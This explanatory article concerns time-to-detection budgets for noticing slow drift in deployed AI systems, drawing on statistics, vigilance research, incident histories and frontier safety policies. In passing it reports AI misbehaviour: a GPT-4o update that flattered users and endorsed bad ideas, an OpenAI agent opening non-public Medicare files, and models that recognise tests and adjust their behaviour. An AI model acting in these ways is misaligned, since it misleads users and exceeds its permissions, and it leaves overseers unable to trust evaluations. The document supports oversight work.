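# Time-to-detection budgets for monitoring gradually changing AI systems

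## What a time-to-detection budget is

A time-to-detection budget is the longest time a change in an AI system can go unnoticed and still leave its overseers enough time to decide and act before the change becomes intolerable. It matters most for slow changes, which can continue for weeks or months before any test could distinguish them from random variation.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, gives the example of a travel assistant that has recommended non-stop flights first for months, as its operator instructed. Then the provider of the underlying language model quietly updates the model, and the assistant starts to ignore the instruction occasionally. No error message appears, and although satisfaction scores dip, nobody notices the pattern until it has gone on for weeks.

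A slower decline is even harder to detect. Suppose 95% of the assistant's answers are acceptable at first, and that rate falls by half a percentage point a week. The operator tests the assistant every Monday, but even an unchanged assistant's score would rise or fall by about three points from one week to the next, because language models answer the same question differently each time. No weekly drop is larger than chance could explain, yet after a year only 69% of the answers are acceptable.

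A time-to-detection budget for gradual change combines ideas from industrial quality control, the statistics of trends and the evaluation of AI systems, and there seems to be no settled literature under this name. The link to quality control is the most explicit. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the monitoring of deployed language models as statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a production line has drifted. Monitoring then means checking whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good.

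### The terms

The *onset* of a change is the moment the monitored quantity starts to move, whether or not anyone can see it. For the travel assistant, it is that Monday in spring, though the operator does not know which Monday. The *detection delay* is the time from onset to a correct alarm, and the budget sets its maximum. A *reading* is one complete run of the chosen measure on the system, here all of Monday's test questions. The *test interval* is the time between two readings, here a week.

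The *baseline* is the fixed reference state with which overseers compare later readings, so it determines what counts as a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models (that is, trained them further) on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see how far their behaviour would shift. In an exploratory comparison with the original model, one model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct advice alone, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan's main comparisons do not show this large drop because they used the model trained on correct advice as the baseline. That was the right choice for isolating the effect of the harmful content, but an operator who wants to know whether the product is still safe would need to compare it with the original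 model.

A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has changed, and a *missed change* is a real change that raises no alarm. Kaplan measured how much apparent change is only noise by running a *null test*, which compares a system with itself, on 40 model set-ups. On questions about self-interest, two runs of the same set-up typically differed by about 3 points, and in 2 of the 40 cases the usual statistical test wrongly flagged the difference as real. At roughly that rate, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year on a system that never changed.

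It is harder to say what counts as a miss when the change is slow. If Monday's reading doesn't detect a two-point fall in week 4, little harm is done as long as a later reading detects it in time. The usual danger with a gradual change is detecting it too late, which is why the budget is measured in weeks.

### The clock

Detection time is counted from the onset of the change, not from the first bad reading. The table below shows this for the travel assistant. It uses the precision from Kaplan, whose test of 30 questions, each in six wordings, could detect a 3.2-point shift 80% of the time in a model that started near 95%. It also assumes that the operator waits for a second low reading before raising an alarm, then takes two weeks to decide and one more week to restore an earlier version.

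| Stage | Weeks after onset | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0 | 0 |
| First measurable effect | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Next reading | 7 | 3.5 |
| Alarm, after a second low reading | 8 | 4.0 |
| Human decision | 10 | 5.0 |
| Response in force | 11 | 5.5 |

The detection delay is eight weeks. Suppose the operator can accept a loss of at most six points, which the assistant reaches in week 12, and needs three weeks to decide and respond. The budget is then nine weeks, and the monitor meets it with one week to spare. These dates are typical but not guaranteed, because the test still misses a 3.2-point loss one time in five.

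If the operator instead runs the same test every four weeks, the first reading after the effect becomes measurable comes in week 8 and the confirming reading in week 12. The response takes effect in week 15, by which time 7.5 points have been lost.

Most of the eight weeks pass before the fall is large enough to measure. Only a more precise measure would shorten this stage, however diligent the staff are. More frequent readings shorten the wait that follows. The *alarm rule* is the stated procedure for deciding from a series of readings whether to raise an alarm. A less cautious rule raises the alarm sooner but also produces more false alarms.

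After the alarm, the delay comes from people and organisations. Xie lists several responses that an alarm may trigger: recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review and the suspension of a single feature. These differ in how soon they end the harm. Suspending a feature ends the harm from that feature, but an audit starts another investigation, and the assistant keeps losing half a point a week while the auditors work.

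### Kinds of change

Most change-detection theory assumes a *step*, a change that happens all at once. The travel assistant's decline is a *ramp*, a change that grows steadily from its onset. In experiments on artificial data and on brain recordings of epileptic seizures, *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) found that methods built for steps can misdate a gradual change or miss it. A step large enough to see shows up at about the next reading, because every reading after the step carries the whole effect, whereas the early readings on a ramp carry almost none of it.

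*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports what looks like a step. The study's coupling coefficient averaged 1.18 across eight runs of a test in May 2026 that used a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as evaluator. In eight identical runs in June, it was exactly zero every time. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but this is an inference. With only two batches a month apart, a steep ramp between them can't be ruled out.

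Some quantities are always changing. The test scores of successive AI models, for example, tend to rise, so an overseer who checks only whether they have changed will always find that they have. The overseer may instead need to look for a change in the speed of the trend. The onset of that change is the moment the trend bends, and finding it takes several readings to establish the old speed and several more to establish the new one.

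A change of *capability* alters what a system can do, such as finding flaws in software without help. A change of *behaviour* alters what it tends to do, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting being switched off or putting non-stop flights first. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes separate triggers for capability and behavioural drift in its rules for when a provider must disclose a change or evaluate the system again. The distinction matters for a budget because a slightly less obedient assistant does a little harm from the first week, while a growing capability may do none until it is strong enough for somebody to misuse.

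Changes also differ in where they happen, and many occur inside a deployed system that keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users experience without a corresponding public disclosure. A new safety filter or a revised set of standing instructions can qualify, even if the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while moving it through several models. DeepSeek's changelog records upgrades of this kind, so an attentive customer could know of them, but only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently stands for.

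Continuous measurement makes it easier to judge how common undisclosed changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 hosted model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and concluded that such changes are pervasive for both open and closed models. The method detects changes but does not show whether they are harmful.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates *version drift*, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. In both cases the old audit result stays on file, and nothing in it shows that it is out of date.

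The customer can also cause the change, by fine-tuning the model or just by using it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, can change its behaviour through its prompts, memory and tools while its weights stay the same. The effect of accumulated context alone is less clear. Kaplan placed 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice in the conversation before each question, as though the model had given the advice itself. The model's answers did not shift measurably, but it left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none after correct advice, because it kept reasoning until it reached its text limit.

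Across successive models, change comes in steps, each with a public release date. These steps look like a smooth trend on a chart covering several years, but overseers get a new measurement only when there is a new model to test.

### When nobody sees the onset

People use "unseen onset" for two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, the readings show that something has changed but not when the change began. The travel operator in week 8 can tell that the score has fallen by about four points, but the readings are so noisy that the fall may be a few weeks or a few months old. The operator therefore can't tell how long the monitor took to detect it or how many customers got bad advice, and it is prudent to count from the earliest date consistent with the readings. The monitor can still detect the change, and more readings will make it clearer, and usually its date as well.

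In other cases the readings do not show the change at all. Kaplan's clearest example is a model whose training data were three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched on, its self-interest score stayed within 3 points of that of the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. An operator who tested every Monday with reasoning on could have missed the change for years. Adding questions would have made the score more precise but would not have revealed the change.

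In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) defines evaluation blindness as a condition in which a system is failing, but a measure gives values indistinguishable from those of a healthy system and no other signal reveals the failure. Bajaj notes that the mean time to detection is then infinite under a fixed set of measures. No time-to-detection budget can be met in that case, so overseers need a different measure or precautions that take effect without an alarm.

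### The moving baseline

The travel operator compared each Monday with the Monday before and never saw more than half a point of real change. The same thing happens when a developer compares each new version only with the previous one. Every comparison starts from a reference that has already declined a little, so nobody assesses the total decline.

Drug regulators call this problem *bio-creep*. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one, a line of approved drugs can get steadily worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software scored on the share of ill patients it flags and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the scores switched roles with each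 version. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either score as long as the other improved. Each version was therefore acceptable compared with the one before, but both scores fell by 1.25 points every two versions. When each version was tested against the last approved one, the software ended significantly worse on both scores than it began. Policies that tested against all earlier approved versions limited the decline.

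The first version should not be the only reference. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. Testing against the first version alone did worst, about as badly as approving everything, because the original had become too easy to beat. Testing against the last approved version gave the best average performance, so that comparison is useful, but it cannot be the only one.

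The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also asked for a cumulative check. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), the agency's position is that makers should compare a device, at every change, with the version the FDA most recently cleared, and consider the cumulative impact of all changes since then. An earlier safety policy of the AI company Anthropic also counted from a fixed point. According to the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, or effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods) had grown more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment. One participant objected that "routinely" sets no deadline. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes Risk Reports among its main parts.

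Small tolerances add up quickly. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) considers a series of updates, each with a declared scope of answers it may change, and derives a limit on how far the other answers can drift over the whole series. If each update may alter one in a hundred answers outside its scope, the limit no longer rules anything out after about a hundred updates. That is the worst case, in which every update alters different answers and no later update restores them. Comparing consecutive versions cannot show whether a system is in that case. For example, the drift statistic in *RADE* (2026) is the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or declining. It identifies requests to inspect, but fifty small values in a row could mean either that the changes cancelled out or that they accumulated.

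Automatic monitors can move the baseline without anyone deciding to. Browne describes detectors that keep re-estimating the normal state from incoming data. During a slow change, they include the early part of the change in that estimate, so they detect the rest late or never.

A baseline cannot always stay fixed, partly because providers withdraw old models. Lonkar proposes a *bridge test*, which compares the new reference directly with the old one before the switch, and a running total of the losses that overseers have tolerated across replacements. Each replacement uses up some of the permitted decline. Lonkar derives the limit mathematically, under stated assumptions about sampling and scoring, and has not yet tried it on a real agent.

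## How long people have taken to notice

The travel operator missed a slow decline because it compared each score with the one before. People make much the same mistake when looking for a visual change, even when they know something is changing and have no other task. Psychologists have measured how often people miss changes that happen over seconds and hours. For deployed AI systems there are only case histories, and in most of them nobody outside the company can date the start of the change to within a month.

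### Looking straight at a slow change

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over twelve seconds, such as a chimney fading away or an object changing colour. The viewers knew that something was changing, and their only task was to click on it when the film ended. Eleven people who looked for objects appearing or vanishing found 64% of them, while twelve others who looked for colour changes found 31%.

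The changes were large enough that nine other people, shown the same pairs of pictures swapped in an instant, found 97% of the object changes and 92% of the colour changes. The size of the altered area did not predict which gradual changes people found. The low scores for gradual changes may even overstate how often people noticed them, because people who saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what might change picked the right spot for 16% of the objects and 20% of the colours.

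In another version, a blank screen hid the moment of change for a quarter of a second. People then found 41% of the colour changes, more than those who watched the whole change. Simons and colleagues speculate that people who watch a change expect to notice it and so don't memorise the scene, whereas people who expect an interruption do. One participant in a pilot study decided on her own to study the opening picture, shut her eyes until the film was over, and compare the final picture with what she remembered.

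She uses a fixed baseline. An operator who reads some of the assistant's answers every day is like the people watching the film. The operator would do better to keep a set of answers from the first month and compare this month's answers with them.

### Long watches and rare events

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review about tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest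 of a two-hour session.

A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, urging people to try harder, also improved it sharply. Warning them beforehand to be especially alert at a certain time had no effect. Telling people to "stay vigilant" is therefore a poor safeguard, and anyone who must read AI outputs for hours needs short shifts.

For oversight that lasts months, the cause of the decline in detection matters more than its timing. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity), or they may see as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting anything (a stricter criterion). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this dispute to the early 1960s, when one pair of researchers found a stricter criterion and another found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate also consider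 a third explanation, that watchers stop looking for a while, which would be hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two.

Many experiments suggest that watchers miss more signals over time because they raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that they do this because they learn how rare signals are. An overseer could learn the same thing from months without a signal. A low score that would have prompted a meeting in the first month might be dismissed in the tenth, even though it is just as clear. If so, it helps to write down the alarm rule at the start, before anyone gets used to seeing no signals.

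People also miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported "disturbingly inaccurate performance" when people searched for things that seldom appeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when the proportion of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-search game spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

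Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had mammographers read the same cancers in two settings. The mammographers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common. This is the most convincing of the results, since neither the readers' training nor the difficulty of the images can explain the gap.

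People miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and sometimes answer before they have finished looking. An operator with a week to study one result has less reason to rush. But slowing people down does not solve the problem, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists earlier attempts that failed, including an enforced delay before answering and a display of the areas the searcher had not yet looked at. In the paper's own experiments, people found more of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra searches with known targets. The benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones, which matters for designing drills for human overseers.

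### Leaving it to the machine

Most overseers of AI will rely on software to monitor the systems and will check them when it raises an alarm. This makes overseers prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automatic aid when it is wrong and to overlook problems it fails to flag.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the system had missed, or followed faulty prompts without checking. It gives error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. The article does not give the number of pilots or the details of the tests, so the figure is only a rough guide. The pattern still matters for a detection budget because it affects what people do when the monitor raises no alerts. An operator who takes the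 lack of alerts as proof that the system is working well stops reading its answers, and reading them may be the only other way to notice a change.

Bajaj describes a case in which misplaced trust of this kind lasted for years. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose faulty figures led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors treated the system's output as true, so their audits could not expose its errors. Bajaj counts Horizon among AI failures, a label that fits accounting software poorly, but an organisation could make the same mistake with a language model.

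Overseers can also lose the skill needed to judge an alarm. The World Economic Forum article asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them would stop noticing a strategic omission. The article presents this as an argument and doesn't measure how fast the skill fades.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a paper by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. It identifies more than twenty ways in which current oversight methods could degrade. For example, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Some of the degradation could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends. These findings are expert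 judgements about methods, and the institute did not measure how long overseers took to notice a change.

### From minutes to months

The numbers from these experiments, which used a twelve-second film or a two-hour watch, can't be used to estimate how many weeks a company needs to notice that its assistant has got worse.

In some ways the operator has an easier task than the people in these studies. A skipped step on Mackworth's clock is over in a second, while a gradual change persists and grows, and the operator can go back and check last month's records. If a real change begins once every two years and the operator tests weekly, only about one reading in a hundred is the first to contain a change. The baggage searchers did badly when targets were that rare. But every later reading contains the change too, so the operator gets many more chances to catch it than a baggage screener does.

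In other ways the task is harder. The people in the laboratory knew they were looking for a skipped step or a letter T, but the travel operator may be checking for rude answers when the assistant starts failing to account for non-stop flights. Unlike in a laboratory session, staff can also leave over the months, and their successors may take the system they inherit as normal.

The finding that people can miss a large, visible change does carry over. Attention is unreliable when a change is slow, and people are more likely to miss rare changes because they don't expect them. Comparing the system with stored records on a fixed date depends less on attention and expectation.

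### What happened with AI systems

The two fullest accounts come from AI companies. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote on May 2 that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the results of the scored tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. By April 27, after two days of user feedback, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it began to withdraw the update the next day.

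Anthropic took longer to notice a fault that started small. Its post-mortem of September 17, 2025 describes three faults in the systems that served its Claude models. The first began on August 5 and initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to misconfigured servers. Some users complained early in the month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then, two more faults had begun. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share of requests affected by the first fault, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of August 31. The company's tests had not detected the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

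Users raised the alarm in both cases, but recognition took about three days for the flattery and about three weeks for the first Claude fault. The obvious explanation is size, since the flattery reached a very large number of people at once, while the Claude fault affected fewer than one request in a hundred. Two cases cannot establish this, but we would expect it statistically because smaller changes take longer to detect.

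Outside researchers found other changes by testing the same service twice. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about chance, because the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 50% to 76% on the same questions.

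An operator who logged only the length of GPT-4's answers could have noticed the change on the first day, without knowing any mathematics. Given the same instruction to reason step by step, the March version worked through the problem and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month. ChatGPT's score on questions about short Wikipedia passages dropped from 58% in March to 48% in April, and another notable shift followed between June and July. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an unchanged model name. Kaplan reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

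The table lists these cases alongside the GPT-4o evaluator whose coupling coefficient fell to zero between May and June 2026. "Recognition" is the point at which someone concluded that the system had changed, and "disclosure" is the first full public account.

| Case | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Disclosure | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Between the March and June versions | Undated | By July | July 2023 | Outside researchers |
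| ChatGPT, 2023 | Between the March and April readings | April reading | Undated | After the September reading | Outside researchers, monthly test |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | April 24–25 | Testers' unease before launch | April 27 | May 2 | User complaints and staff review |
| Claude faults, 2025 | August 5, then late August | User reports in early August | Late August | September 17 | User complaints |
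| ChatGPT-5 | Within a two-month gap | Second test | After the second test | 2026 | Outside researchers |
| GPT-4o as evaluator, 2026 | Between the May and June batches | June batch | After the June batch | 2026 | Outside researchers |

Only the two company cases have enough information to calculate a detection delay. The researchers' cases give a range at best. If two tests are two months apart, a change found at the second could be anywhere from one day to two months old. The gap depends on when the researchers chose to test, so it is weak evidence of how fast people notice.

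The table lists no case in which a provider's scheduled test found the change. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests missed their changes. In the other four cases, the provider may have known that it had altered something without knowing how that affected the answers.

### The claim of 168 hours

According to Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness*, developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in March 2023 reported changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, though OpenAI had announced no update. Their forum posts revealed the change "approximately 168 hours after it began".

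The earlier sources do not support this. OpenAI had only released GPT-4 in the middle of that March. Writing in July, Chen and colleagues knew of two major versions available through the same interface, from March and June, so the change they documented was between those two. They give no date for the first complaint. *ChatLog* did find a shift between March and April, but in ChatGPT, and its monthly readings are too far apart to measure a one-week delay.

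In the text, Bajaj cites no source for the incident. The figure of 168 hours is exactly seven days, which looks more like someone's "about a week" converted into hours than a log entry. An unrecorded change in March is still possible, but the figure is too unreliable to base a budget on.

The paper's other detection times need similar care. Of Bajaj's 50 incidents, 36 come from public records and 14 are composites of anonymised company experience. The median detection time for model drift, 120 hours, is based on only four public incidents. A second expert labelled the type of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time, but this agreement does not cover how long people took to find the failures. The paper's worked example of a failure budget also contains an error. Bajaj reports that a credit service has used 50% of its allowance, but the paper's own formula gives 5%.

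In 19 of the 36 public incidents, no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the failure from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. This finding is more reliable than those that depend on exact times. The share of incidents without an alert varied by type of failure. All four infrastructure failures, such as overloaded servers, set off ordinary error alarms, but none of the five failures of the evaluation itself triggered an alert.

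### When the company knows

Reporting a problem can add further delay after it is detected. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

The agent opened the files on a particular day rather than drifting gradually, so nobody had to wait for a trend to rise above the noise. The 84-day delay therefore came entirely from the human and organisational stages. The company found out at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the files were opened, and told the government 10 to 40 days later.

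The travel operator allowed three weeks to decide and respond. That is plausible when the organisation that gets the alarm can also fix the problem, but less so when someone else has to act. OpenAI needed only a day after April 27, 2025 to start withdrawing its flattering model. The Australian government could do nothing about the Medicare files until September 10, so it had to count the whole twelve weeks as delay.

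### The changes that are missing

The table makes people look quicker to notice changes than they are, because it leaves out changes that nobody noticed, whether those have ended or are still going on.

Counting only the changes that people noticed can make detection look much faster than it was. Suppose ten changes begin on the same day. People notice four within a month, two after a year, and four never. Someone who compiles a table two years later will find six cases with a median delay of less than a month, although the median for all ten is a year. Someone who compiles it after six months will find only the first four and conclude that people always notice within a month.

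This problem is worst for slow changes. The table dates only two onsets to within a day or two, and both came from company deployments, whose release dates the company can look up. None of the six cases has been shown to be a steady, gradual change, though the Claude faults, which spread in jumps, come closest. Complaints are also more likely to reveal changes that annoy people. Users who like being flattered may not object to a little more flattery each month, and no company takes complaints about a general change such as the 2024 speed-up in AI progress.

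Public records also bias the evidence towards severe failures, whereas a slow change begins with minor ones. Bajaj drew on court documents, regulatory filings, company post-mortems, academic papers and the press, and acknowledges that minor failures seldom appear in them.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used hourly queries to record when the models' outputs shifted, which gives a useful count of changes that does not depend on complaints. It did not record when, or whether, any users noticed.

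## Setting the budget

Past cases show how long people took to notice a change, which may be much longer than the time they had. The time available for detection depends on how soon the change could become intolerable and how long people need to decide and act.

### Working backwards from harm

Let H be the time from onset to the intolerable level at the fastest plausible rate of change. The monitoring is fast enough only if

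test interval + statistical delay + decision time + response time ≤ H

The statistical delay is the time it takes for a trend to become distinguishable from noise in the measure, plus the time for any further readings the alarm rule requires. Decision time runs from the alarm to a decision, and response time from the decision until the remedy takes effect.

The whole test interval counts because a change may begin, or become measurable, just after a clean reading. The budget has to cover this worst case, rather than the average wait of half an interval, because nobody knows the date of onset in advance. The travel assistant's decline became measurable after 6.4 weeks, and the next Monday test was four days later. If the onset had been timed so that the decline became measurable just after a Monday test, the operator would have waited a full week for the next test and another week for the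 confirming one. The detection delay would have been 8.4 weeks, out of a budget of nine.

A rule that waits for a second low reading therefore takes two test intervals. The travel operator can leave at most 1.3 weeks between tests under that rule, or 2.6 weeks if one low reading is enough.

A faster decline shows up sooner but leaves less time to respond, and people do not decide any faster because of it. The operator's test can reliably find a loss of 3.2 points, and the limit is six, so the operator has 2.8 points of further decline in which to act. That decline takes 5.6 weeks at half a point a week but only 2.8 weeks at a full point a week, which is less than the three weeks the operator needs to decide and respond. Even hourly tests of the same precision would not solve this. The operator would need a more precise test or a quicker response, for example by keeping the earlier version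 ready to restore.

The fastest plausible rate is usually the hardest number to estimate. The fastest rate seen so far is a starting point, but progress may accelerate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. One is that general AI capabilities will not jump far ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. The paper deliberately assumes no limit on progress per month or year, because AI systems that automate research could speed up their own development and leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". If that happened, an H based on past years would be too long.

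If a single update could take a system past the intolerable level, H is zero and no test interval is short enough, so the developer has to test the update before anyone relies on it. A time-to-detection budget is useful for changes that build up after such a test, or in small steps that each pass it.

### The maintenance rule

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem when they decide how often to inspect a part. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report for the US Department of Defense, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines distinguished a potential failure, when an inspector can find that a part is going wrong, from a functional failure, when the part no longer does its job. The interval between inspections must be shorter than the time from potential failure to functional failure. John Moubray, whose later textbook popularised the method, considered an interval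 of half that time sufficient in most cases.

Suppose a worn bearing vibrates measurably eight weeks before it seizes. A mechanic who inspects it every four weeks will find the fault with at least four weeks left to replace the bearing. If the spare part takes six weeks to arrive, inspecting every four weeks is not often enough, even though it follows the rule of setting the interval to half the time between the first detectable sign and failure.

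The travel operator would have the same problem. The assistant's loss takes 5.6 weeks to grow from measurable to intolerable, so the rule of half allows 2.8 weeks between tests. In the worst case, that leaves 2.8 weeks to act, about a day less than the operator needs. The budget inequality is safer than a fixed fraction because it includes the time needed to respond.

The maintenance rule also assumes that the inspector can detect the fault. Nowlan and Heap recommended this kind of inspection only for parts that show a detectable sign of trouble and have a reasonably consistent warning time. Airlines can learn the signs and warning times from the many worn parts they remove. Overseers of AI have far fewer examples of slow decline, and the same model may decline differently next time. Their tests also miss some faults, and if a change doesn't affect the score, there is no warning time to divide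 in half.

### How far a capability can grow between tests

For a capability, the intolerable level is usually one that the developer's safeguards cannot yet contain. A common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in a three-month gap between tests and about 2.8 in a six-month gap. A system that could do eight-hour tasks at the last test might be doing 13-hour tasks after three months and 23-hour tasks after six.

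The horizon keeps growing while people decide and respond. If a developer tests every six months and needs another three to put new safeguards in place, the horizon can grow by a factor of 4.8 in those nine months. If the safeguards must be in place before its systems can do 40-hour tasks, the developer would have to act when a test shows a horizon of about eight hours. With tests every three months, it could wait until a test shows about 14 hours. The gap between the level that prompts action and the 40-hour limit is the *safety buffer*. These figures measure only growth in ability, and a system with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

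A buffer is useful only if the tests can measure progress below the limit. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider a decision-maker who fears that software developers working inside critical infrastructure could use AI to attack it. The danger threshold in their example is a system whose code spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. If a test counted only complete attacks, model after model might score zero until one scored above 10% with little warning. They recommend measuring checkpoints along the way to success, and testing at difficulties within a margin of the threshold as well as at the threshold.

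They also want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, which shortens the decision time because nobody has to debate the threshold when the results arrive. A test suite is also useful only for a limited time, because systems eventually solve its hardest tasks. A developer that relies on a suite for two years of warnings should check that it will still contain unsolved tasks in the second year.

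### Buffers in compute and in months

Developers have often expressed buffers in effective compute instead of months. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, combined a sixfold buffer with a new assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. The buffer meant that a model just below the warning level should need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If the next test came after a fourfold increase, the developer would have a further 1.5-fold increase in which to decide and respond.

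How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's current policy illustrates normal progress with ninefold growth in a year, and progress at double that rate with 81-fold growth in a year. The table applies both rates to the original buffer.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| The sixfold buffer lasts | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| The fourfold test interval takes | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
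| Time left to decide and respond | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

When growth doubles, a compute-based interval makes the tests come twice as often, but it also halves the time left for people to act. A committee that needs two months to approve new safeguards would then be too late. The three-month limit would have brought the test forward in both cases, leaving 6.8 months at the slower rate and 1.9 months at the faster one.

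Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

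Uncertainty about the size of a buffer is a reason to act earlier, as well as to distrust any precise figure for it. Anthropic did something like this with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

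Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, provided for "early warning evaluations" with an *alert threshold*, a result indicating that a model may be approaching a critical capability level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds *tracked capability levels* for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers a proportionate assessment and mitigation process. This gives people more time if a model takes longer to get from the tracked level to the critical one than they take to test, decide and respond.

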